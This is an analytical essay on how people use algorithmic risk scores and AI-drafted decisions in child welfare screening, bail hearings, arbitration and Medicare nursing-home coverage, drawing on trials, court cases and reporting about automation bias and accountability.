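The researchers had no exact record of which reports went to morning and afternoon teams before the launch, which might hide a larger effect or create a small one. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was the same. The two sessions probably received different kinds of report, and without the earlier records it is hard to know whether that difference was stable over time. Haim and Vaithianathan adjusted for it statistically,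 but random assignment would have removed the problem.

They also found that the scores predicted later removals much better than the staff's decisions did. But the developers had built the formula to predict removal, while the staff were deciding whom to visit. A team that skips a family already under close supervision may be using its time well, even if a court later removes the child.

Recordings of such meetings help explain why scores might change so little. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a 1-to-20 score, also developed with Vaithianathan's centre, and had randomly chosen which teams could see it. None of the researchers had helped develop the tool.

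Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away, saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to old records or to particular risk factors, or that it lacked information about the family's present circumstances. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. The workers accepted the idea of ranking families by risk but thought they could usually do better than the tool. The researchers saw no principled resistance to it.

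The workers' complaints about the tool were largely correct, since its designers had built it mainly on history. Explaining away a score may still sometimes be stubbornness, and a team that does so whenever a score is inconvenient will learn nothing from the tool. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether a team that said "that's just the old case" had checked.

The recordings come from a short period soon after the tool was introduced, and they do not contradict the trial by Grimon and Mills. A team can keep its decision and still have examined the family more closely because of the score. Counting changed decisions would miss this, as well as cases where the score helped a team reach its initial decision. The larger experiment in Douglas County also found modest effects, but it assigned scores to teams each day, so a family reported twice could move between the groups. That would make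 any lasting benefit harder to detect.

### Allegheny County's wrong scores

Much of the public argument over these tools began in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county introduced its screening tool in August 2016. From the start, the county's rule was to investigate families who scored above a high-risk threshold unless a supervisor agreed not to.

For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs, so call screeners saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Screeners had changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

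This is some of the best evidence that people do more than approve what a machine proposes. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up much of the information behind the score, so a score that was too low for a worrying family could look odd to them. The official who decides a veteran's claim from an incomplete summary may have nothing else to check it against. The screeners were also only less likely to follow wrong scores, so many wrong scores may still have gone unnoticed.

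Screeners' own accounts are consistent with this. In interviews and observations that Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022, screeners described relying on details that the model did not have. They also knew that the tool was predicting something different from what they were trying to decide. Less encouragingly, they described pressure from the organisation over how they used the score. Workers who must justify overriding a score to a manager, but not agreeing with it, have less freedom than the teams in Colorado had.

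Research on race in Allegheny seems contradictory because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that workers using it reduced the gap to 9 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose team included Vaithianathan, compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and credited it with reducing disparities. These findings can both be true, since workers using the tool may have been fairer than either the tool alone or workers without it.

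The county's official 2019 evaluation, by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, also compared the periods before and after the launch, and found smaller racial disparities afterward in the cases the county opened. According to Grimon and Mills, evaluations of this type have given less clear evidence on whether children were better off. In a before-and-after comparison, the tool's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the same years, such as changes in staff, policy or the kinds of report that came in.

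### The parents' complaint

None of these studies examines what a parent can do about a score. In 2023 the Associated Press reported on two parents with disabilities whose baby the county had taken into foster care. The parents allege that they were told a machine had labelled them high-risk. The Associated Press also reported that US Justice Department lawyers were examining concerns that the tool might discriminate against disabled people.

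The parents' account is an allegation, and an official inquiry does not by itself establish discrimination. The county has said that the score helps screeners decide whether to investigate, not whether to remove a child. If so, a high score could have led to an investigation, but the reasons for what happened afterwards should be in the investigator's evidence and the court's decision. To establish whether the score mattered, someone would need to know what it was, which records raised it, who saw it and what they did next.

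Disability could affect a score even if nobody intended it to. A model that uses records of benefits or psychiatric treatment may raise a parent's score because they sought help. Leaving disability out, as the developers did in Colorado, removes its most direct effect, but past reports still affect the score, and a disabled mother whom neighbours and nurses report more readily will have more of them. A worker who meets her could recognise this, but the screening team usually decides without meeting her, and in the Colorado trial it saw the score without an explanation.

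### Where discretion helped

The clearest reason for human discretion to help here is that workers had information the model lacked, including what the caller had said that day and which allegations legally require a visit. This advantage came partly from the tool's design, because the agency that worked with Grimon and Mills deliberately kept the current allegation out of the formula. The agency also trained workers with examples in which the score alone would mislead them.

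Group discussion may also have helped, though the evidence is thin. In Colorado, somebody had to read out the caller's account, nobody could approve a score alone, and a worker who wanted to dismiss a high score had to persuade several colleagues. Larger teams seemed to gain a little more from the tool, but the difference could be chance, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. The teams in the other two counties also discussed their cases, and their decisions changed less.

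There is better evidence for letting staff disagree with the score. Teams that could depart from it without penalty left few high-scoring children in danger, and Allegheny's screeners corrected some errors even though they had to ask a supervisor. This freedom would have been much less useful without the caller's account, because a team that saw only the score would have had no grounds for disagreeing.

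That advantage may not last. A language model can now read a caller's account, so an agency could easily add the account to the formula, which would probably make the score more accurate. Grimon and Mills warn that giving the algorithm more data is not necessarily better when people make the final decision, because workers may contribute most when they know what the tool has left out. An agency could test this by giving half its teams a score that includes the call and the other half a score that leaves it out, then comparing child injuries between the two groups a year later.

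## Judges given a risk score, and arbitrators given a drafted award

A screening team in Colorado can argue about a score before it decides. A judge at an American bail hearing decides alone, often within minutes, and in some counties sees a risk score. In one new form of private arbitration, the arbitrator receives a complete draft decision with reasons. The score and the draft are both decision support, because a person signs the result, but they leave that person with very different amounts of work.

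### What the Public Safety Assessment tells a judge

Suppose the police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest a man for theft. At his first court appearance, a judge has to choose between a signature bond, which lets him go without paying anything, and cash bail, which he must deposit with the court before it releases him. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that forecasts what a defendant would do if released. It uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. The judge sees a six-level score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. The formula is far simpler than a language model. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, its weights seem to come from an ordinary statistical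 regression and to have been rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

A second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, turns the three results into a single recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. It accounts for the county's resources and how much misbehaviour the county is willing to risk. This formula therefore contains the main value judgement, which someone made before any arrest.

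### The release that never happened

To measure whether the score helps, researchers have to count the judge's mistakes, but they can observe only one kind. Court records show when a defendant the judge released misses his court date. If the judge sets cash bail for a defendant who would have come back anyway, the mistake is not recorded, because he never got the release that would have revealed it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They cannot assume that he would have behaved like the defendants the judge released, since the judge may have treated him differently for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat he made in court.

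Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, got round the problem with a trial in Dane County. Chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment in each case. Suppose there are 1,000 arrestees in each group, and let G be the number in each who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the score, the judge releases 600 of these people and so needlessly sets bail for G − 600. With the score, the judge releases 620 of them and needlessly sets bail for G − 620. The change in needless bail is:

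(G − 620) − (G − 600) = −20

Because G cancels out, the researchers can tell how many needless bail decisions the score prevents, though they still cannot tell how many the judge makes. The method requires that showing the judge the score affects the arrestee only through the judge's decision. If the judge told an arrestee that he had been scored as dangerous, the arrestee might behave differently, which would spoil the comparison.

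### What the score changed in Dane County

The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The table shows how often the judge and the formula agreed.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, formula cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, formula a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

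The judge agreed with the formula in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing the score and in about 75 per cent after seeing it, so most of the agreement in the second group would have occurred without it. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not the judge saw the score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving the judge a risk score did not change the judge's error rate by more than chance could explain. This was true for each outcome (missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes) and for each group of arrestees (men, women, white and non-white).

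This result comes from interim data covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method, ahead of the final analysis. They write that "the same human judge" decided with and without the score, so the result may reflect the habits of one judge or very few. A judge who already gives old convictions and missed court dates about the same weight as the formula does would learn little from the score, while a newly appointed judge might learn more. The method also counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended after release, even if bail would not have prevented the offence.

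### The formula and a language model on their own

The trial never let the formula decide alone, but the researchers could still compare it with the judge. Where the two agreed, they made the same mistakes, so those cases cancel out. Where the formula recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, the records show what the person did. The only unknown outcomes that affect the comparison are for people the formula would have released and the judge did not, about 9 per cent of cases in the group without scores. The researchers assumed first the best and then the worst behaviour from those people, which gave a range for the difference between formula and judge.

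Across that range, the formula would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, especially on non-white arrestees. The formula and the judge did not differ significantly in how often they would have released someone who then missed court or offended.

Much of the formula's poor result reflects how strictly the county had set the Decision-Making Framework, which it could relax. The formula recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of cases led to a new violent crime, so most of the people whom any system holds to prevent one would not have committed it. A system that holds more people will therefore almost inevitably make more errors of this kind. If wrongly holding someone and wrongly releasing someone count equally, a judge who released everyone would be right about violent crime roughly 95 per cent of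 the time.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied how much each error counts. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the formula if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, needless bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those values, neither was clearly better. Many people would say that needless bail is much less than a third as bad as a violent assault, and for them the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the formula is better.

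The researchers then gave the same facts about each arrestee to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and told it to decide as a Dane County judge would. Its decisions were also harsher than the human judge's and contained more errors overall. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, and it was not given what anyone said at the hearing. But its instructions were to set bail if the risks were "too high", and they didn't define how high that was. A newer model might forecast better, but someone would still have to tell it how much risk is too much.

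The trial also suggests that risk scores might be worth showing only when those for missed court dates and new crimes are relatively high and the violence flag is on. This was the best rule the researchers found, and it would have prevented about one error in every 100 cases.

### Why the effects have been small

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider research and concluded that risk-scoring tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They call the Dane County trial the first randomised field test of risk scores in court. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found fewer people imprisoned and slightly less reoffending where courts used the tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed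 their predictions in 7 per cent of cases.

The scores might be of little use, or judges might be ignoring good advice, and there is some evidence for each. In tests, six pretrial tools ranked a person who later fails above one who does not in 64 to 73 pairs out of 100, compared with 76 for the Colorado child protection tool. This accuracy is useful but hardly decisive for a judge who has the file and the defendant in front of her.

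By contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. In simulation, their machine-learning model cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that inconsistency was part of the problem. These findings are compatible with the Dane County result because their model was much more elaborate than the PSA, and they compared it with judges at equal jailing rates, while the formula in Dane County recommended cash bail far more often than the judge did.

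Judges vary in how well they use their freedom to depart from a score. In a study of 62 judges that the review describes, some did better than the algorithm they overrode. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, a poor predictor of misconduct.

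The review found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. That is reassuring, but the finding may not extend to drafted awards. A judge given a score still has to reach her own decision before she can sign anything, a step that an arbitrator given a finished draft can skip.

### How an AI system drafts an award

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, the parties agree to accept a neutral person's decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that administers such cases, launched the AI Arbitrator. According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the association built it with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents.

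Suppose an electrical subcontractor claims $40,000 from a builder that withheld the final payment because the wiring was three weeks late. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files online and pays $2,500. The builder then has ten working days to agree to the procedure. If it refuses, the subcontractor gets the $2,500 back, and if their contract already provides for the association's arbitration, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. If it agrees, both sides have consented to have the AI write "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises.

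There is no hearing. The two sides take turns to file their arguments and documents, with ten working days for each filing, and neither the system nor the arbitrator considers anything else. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and each side can correct the summary. It then writes an account of the whole case, including a timeline and the main issues, and both sides can comment on this account. It also selects the arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object if it suspects bias, and the association will then replace that arbitrator.

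According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the arbitrator first edits a list of key issues and then comments on the AI's analysis of each one. The system drafts an award with brief reasons, which may cover damages, lawyers' fees and who pays the costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties see none of this work, only the signed award. They can ask the arbitrator to correct a typing or calculation error in it, but the arbitrator cannot reopen the decision.

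Letting the parties correct the summary is a useful safeguard. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) calls the parties "the first level of human oversight". The builder knows which emails it sent and, with $40,000 at stake, has good reason to notice if one is missing. Many of the carers whom Meers and colleagues surveyed wanted people whose social workers use AI notes to have the same chance to correct them. But the summary is the most procedural part of the work. More of the judgement is in the analysis, which only the arbitrator checks.

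The association could let the parties comment on the draft too. Many California judges publish a tentative ruling before a hearing so that the lawyers can argue against it. Allowing comments would take more time, and the losing side would use the chance to reargue the whole case, but both sides would see what the AI had proposed.

### Claims about time and cost

The American Arbitration Association claims that its system cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent, and advertises "100% Human Judgment". The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes the savings figures to early testing. They cannot have come from completed cases, because the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association's page on the tool does not give the number of awards since then, or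 how often arbitrators have changed the draft.

The claims about time are also hard to reconcile with the rules. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's statement that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40 to 50 per cent if the ends of the two ranges correspond. But parties who use all the time the rules allow will take eight weeks to agree to the procedure and exchange documents. The award can take another week, so the case can last 63 days, plus the time for comments on the summary. A case can finish in 45 days only if the parties file early or the association starts counting later. AI can shorten the arbitrator's work, but the parties control much of the timetable.

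The arbitrator has full power to change the draft and the documents needed to check it. It is less certain that the arbitrator has enough time. The award is normally due five working days after the parties' comments, and the $2,500 fee covers both the arbitrator's pay and the association's administration. Even if the whole fee went to an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour, it would pay for little more than six hours. The American Arbitration Association expects the system to increase the speed and volume of cases (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*). If volume grows faster than the number of arbitrators, each draft will get less attention, as code changes did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

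### A number to consider and a decision to undo

A risk score gives a judge one piece of information, and she still has to find and weigh the rest. She can disregard the score without extra work. An arbitrator who agrees with a drafted award only has to sign it, but one who disagrees has to find the error, rewrite the reasons and perhaps recalculate the damages for the same fee. This makes automation bias more likely with a draft than with a score, even if the arbitrator is conscientious.

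Judges are also prone to anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls a later estimate towards it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments that found this in judges and jurors. If a draft award proposes damages of $31,000, an arbitrator who would otherwise have awarded $18,000 may settle on $26,000 and feel that he has corrected the draft.

A draft has one advantage over a score because it includes reasons. The judge in Dane County could not examine the reasoning behind a score of 4 out of 6, but an arbitrator who reads in a draft that the builder gave no notice of the delay can look for the notice in the exhibits. The reasons also make it possible to check the quality of the work afterwards. But they may also be persuasive, and an error is harder to notice in a fluent argument than in a number.

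The association could measure how strongly a draft influences its arbitrators. It could take old, closed cases in which both sides had a reasonable argument and have the system write two drafts for each, one for the claimant and one for the respondent. It would then give each draft to a different set of arbitrators. If claimants won 75 per cent of the time when the draft favoured them and 45 per cent when it did not, the 30-point difference would be the effect of the draft. Counting how often arbitrators edit drafts would reveal much less, because arbitrators may correct punctuation without changing the result.

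### What a court could do about it

A losing party has little chance of finding out how much the arbitrator contributed. Under the rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in any lawsuit about the case, and not to hold the arbitrator or the association liable for anything connected with it. American law already gives arbitrators broad immunity, so this protection is not specific to AI. But it means that an arbitrator's signature provides less accountability than an English director's or a social worker's.

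The nearest court case so far, LaPaglia v. Valve, concerned a human arbitrator from the association, not the AI Arbitrator. The claimant alleged that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on delegation. Other claimants would also struggle, according to Bloomberg Government, because the Federal Arbitration Act lets courts overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that an invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. A bill that the California Senate approved in January 2026 would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, although Horton thinks federal law might override a complete ban on AI in arbitration.

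### Are disputes on paper free of value judgements?

The association does not offer the system for every dispute. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association considers it "not suitable", at least for now, for complex or subjective disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts. Quinn Emanuel cites sceptics who say that assessing a witness's credibility requires a uniquely human form of judgement.

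That is a weak reason for the boundary, because people are poor at detecting lies. A large 2006 review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put average accuracy at 54 per cent, barely better than chance, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list demeanour among the irrelevant cues that mislead judges. A better reason is that a witness can answer questions. An arbitrator at a hearing can ask the builder's site manager why his diary has no entry for the week of the delay. Nobody can ask him under the document procedure, so it should exclude cases that depend on a witness's answers.

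The boundary sorts disputes by type of evidence, but disputes on either side of it can require value judgements. Suppose the contract allows extra time only under a signed change order, and nobody signed one, but the site manager emailed the electrician, "Take the time you need, we'll do the paperwork later." Both documents are in the file and nobody disputes their wording. The arbitrator still has to decide whether to hold the builder to its manager's word or the electrician to the contract. The rules on waiver give some guidance, but an arbitrator who values certainty may apply them differently from one who values fair dealing. Arbitrators face similar choices when they interpret phrases such as "reasonable time" and "substantially complete", and when they decide who pays the legal fees.

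A system trained on past awards will tend to resolve these choices as earlier arbitrators did. That is a reasonable default, and parties may like the predictability. But if those arbitrators were usually strict about paperwork, the system's drafts will probably apply the same strictness. As with bias in social work summaries, someone who reads one draft at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

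### The case for a human judge

The man in Dane County can ask for more than an accurate forecast. The state is about to use force against him, and it does so in the name of people who could be in his position. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that judges should therefore be people who could be judged in turn. A judge knows what it would be like to lose a job over three nights in jail. Even if a machine accounted for that loss correctly, the rule it applied could not be used against it.

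Like a mother under investigation, a defendant can ask for a real hearing and for the judge to give the reasons she acted on. A language model can write good reasons, but they may not describe how it reached the result. A judge's reasons may also be a rationalisation, but she has signed them, the next defendant can quote them to her, and a higher court can reverse her.

Supporters of AI reply that many people never get the hearing this describes. According to the National Law Review, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the association, says that rising caseloads and costs require new technology. A subcontractor owed $15,000 may find that the claim costs more to pursue than it is worth, and a right to a human judge does not help someone who cannot afford to reach one. Delay also harms people, whether a small firm waiting for payment or a man in a cell.

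Another argument for machine decisions is that human judges can be inconsistent. Studies reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found extreme differences between judges in asylum cases, even where courts assigned the cases at random. An older study found that judges setting bail claimed to consider many factors but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. The law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), concluded that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one.

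Lower cost and greater consistency are good reasons to give a judge better information, and they may justify an AI-drafted award where both sides have freely chosen it. They are weaker reasons for removing the judge from a bail hearing, because the defendant did not choose to be there and cannot leave. The defendant should have a right to a decision by a human judge who has time to listen. Two companies with lawyers should be free to give up that right for a cheaper award, as parties to arbitration already give up a public trial and most of their right to appeal.

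Consent becomes doubtful somewhere between these two cases. Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to the AI Arbitrator before any dispute arises, so a small subcontractor might accept it in a standard contract it had no power to change. Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to extend the system to consumer and employment cases. An employee who ticked a box on her first day has not chosen the procedure the way two construction firms can, so the association should ask for her consent again once she knows what the dispute is about.

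### What official guidance tells judges

Guidance for judges generally allows AI to help with preparation but not with the decision. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance, updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name and says that AI does not replace their own reading of the evidence. It allows AI for summarising text and for administrative work, but advises against using it for legal analysis. Interim guidance for American federal courts, in place since July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. That summer, two federal judges withdrew orders containing errors after their staff had used AI to help draft them. The European Union classifies AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk.

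Arbitrators have similar guidance. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the association's general guidance, from March 2025, tells arbitrators to check AI outputs against primary sources and keep complete control of the decision. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators says that using AI does not reduce a tribunal's responsibility for the result. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce is preparing a framework that also leaves the decision with the arbitrator.

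The AI Arbitrator is hard to fit into these rules. It produces both the legal analysis that English judges should not ask AI for and a proposed decision. The association can defend this because the parties, unlike litigants in a public court, agreed to it. The parties also know that AI will be involved, and the association's general guidance requires arbitrators to disclose their use of generative AI when it materially affects the process or the reasoning. English judges generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so someone who loses in an English court may never find out that the judge read an AI summary of her case.

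## Predicted length of stay and the refusal of nursing care

An older American whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home may never learn that software had predicted the date. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, covers limited nursing-home stays after a hospital stay. By 2023 more than 31 million people got their Medicare benefits from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so an insurer generally gains when a patient goes home sooner. Many insurers hire naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave the hospital. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will stay in the nursing home.

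### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who lived alone, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained records of her case. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director, a doctor who reviews cases for the company, had cited the estimate when asserting that she had recovered too far to meet Medicare's criteria. Medical notes from that month recorded her pain at the top of the scale. She could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

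More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the company owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of care. During the dispute she had to use up her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The ruling concerned only her case, so it does not establish how accurate nH Predict is. But a doctor's review of her file before payment stopped had not protected her.

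### What the tool predicts and what Medicare asks

A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation into nH Predict and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar people among six million past patients and produces a six-page report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. An allergy like Walter's would affect the estimate only if the database recorded such allergies and included enough people who had them.

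Medicare's legal test is instead whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only a nursing home can provide. The patient does not have to be improving, because care that maintains someone's condition can qualify. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". Some past patients left because they had a daughter at home and others because their money ran out, but a forecast based on their stays treats both kinds of departure as recoveries.

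The estimate still has good uses. If a coordinator knows that a patient will probably go home in two weeks, she can order a ramp now. Nursing homes have often kept patients longer than necessary because they earned more that way. Most people would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the tool helped them understand what patients needed, but they objected to how managers used the predicted discharge date.

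### A margin of four hours

UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, about a year after Walter's stay. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, the target for 2022 was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. For 2023 the company cut the margin to less than 1 per cent. For a predicted stay of 17 days, those margins are:

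3%: 0.03 × 17 × 24 ≈ 12 hours

1%: 0.01 × 17 × 24 ≈ 4 hours

The target applied to a coordinator's patients taken together, so it did not require judging each old person's recovery to within four hours, which nobody can do. Ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 days in all. One coordinator had 27 patients, and if each had an estimate of 17 days, the combined margin would be about four and a half days. A single patient who caught pneumonia and stayed an extra week would use up more than that.

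The 2023 total also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient with a 17-day estimate returned to hospital on day 5, the coordinator's total would fall by 12 days, so a patient's relapse could help the coordinator meet the target.

Chance would also make the target hard to meet honestly. Suppose the estimates are right on average, but the time patients need varies around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. The average for 27 patients would then vary by about 1.5 days (8 ÷ √27) through luck alone, nine times the margin of 0.17 days. A coordinator who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the target nearly half the time. For 10,000 patients, the variation would shrink to 0.08 days, and the company would meet the target about 98 times in 100.

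naviHealth told STAT that the 1 per cent target used company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. Such a target would be a sensible check on whether the estimates are right overall. But one document listed it among a case manager's own performance goals, and a presentation tracked case managers' results against it month by month. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked for naviHealth as a case manager, said her supervisors held her to it personally. The company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She recalled a manager telling her to ask a nursing home whether it had taught a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery to "butt bump" up and down his stairs.

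Enforcing a prediction also makes it harder to test. If staff work to discharge patients by the predicted date, stays will match the predictions whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

### The doctors who sign

Coordinators could approve more days but could not refuse them. UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, and that only the medical directors can refuse coverage. A coordinator who cannot tell whether care is necessary refers the case to one of these doctors.

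The doctor normally works from a file the coordinator assembled, so pressure on the coordinator affects what the doctor reads. A coordinator worried about her numbers may not argue for more days. Even when coordinators argued, some doctors seem to have paid little attention. In 2021 staff complained that doctors had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care, although the coordinators had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document. In Allegheny County, screeners were less likely to follow wrong risk scores, probably because they could compare the scores with the caller's account, an advantage that doctors give up if they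 skip the coordinator's notes.

Managers also controlled which cases reached the doctors. Until November 2023, frontline staff could not approve skilled care for most permanent nursing home residents, or for many patients with dementia or open wounds. They had to send those requests to a doctor, and two current and former employees said the doctors nearly always refused them. The company disputed this, though it said it did not know its refusal rates. It said these cases were complex and needed a doctor's expertise.

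Patients who won an appeal could soon face another review. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, got two refusals overturned in July 2022 and lost his third appeal within days. He went home with a fever, and the next morning his wife could not wake him because he had bacterial meningitis. naviHealth did not comment on his care, but said that repeated refusals can follow when an obstacle to going home has been removed, or when it disagrees with the outside reviewer. Frequent reviews are risky even if each is fairly reliable. If a weekly review has a one in five chance of wrongly ending payment, a patient who needs five more weeks has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one wrong refusal.

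### The insurer's reply

UnitedHealth Group has maintained since 2023 that doctors make the decisions and use the tool only as a guide. In *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, KFF Health News quotes a naviHealth spokesperson as saying that the predictions "are estimates only". In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth Group goes further and says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict at all.

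Walter's records are hard to reconcile with that, since they show a medical director citing the 16.6 days. They come from another insurer's plan and from before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so they do not prove that its doctors do the same today. The memorandum also acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates for reviewing whether care is still necessary, although it says they use their own clinical judgement to decide the final schedule. Payment may stop at each review, so the schedule can affect how long care is paid for.

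### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the 1 per cent target to limit employees' discretion and disciplined those who departed from the predictions.

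In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's records show the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies nearly all of the complaint's allegations about nH Predict.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. Two claims survive, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on the insurer's coverage documents, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The court will therefore not decide whether Lokken was entitled to more care. If the case reaches trial, the outcome may depend largely on whether a doctor who signs a refusal has really made the decision when software predicted the date and a manager measured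 staff against that prediction.

The plaintiffs have won access to evidence that could help answer this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records on how it evaluated and disciplined coordinators, but not the source code or the underlying data. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

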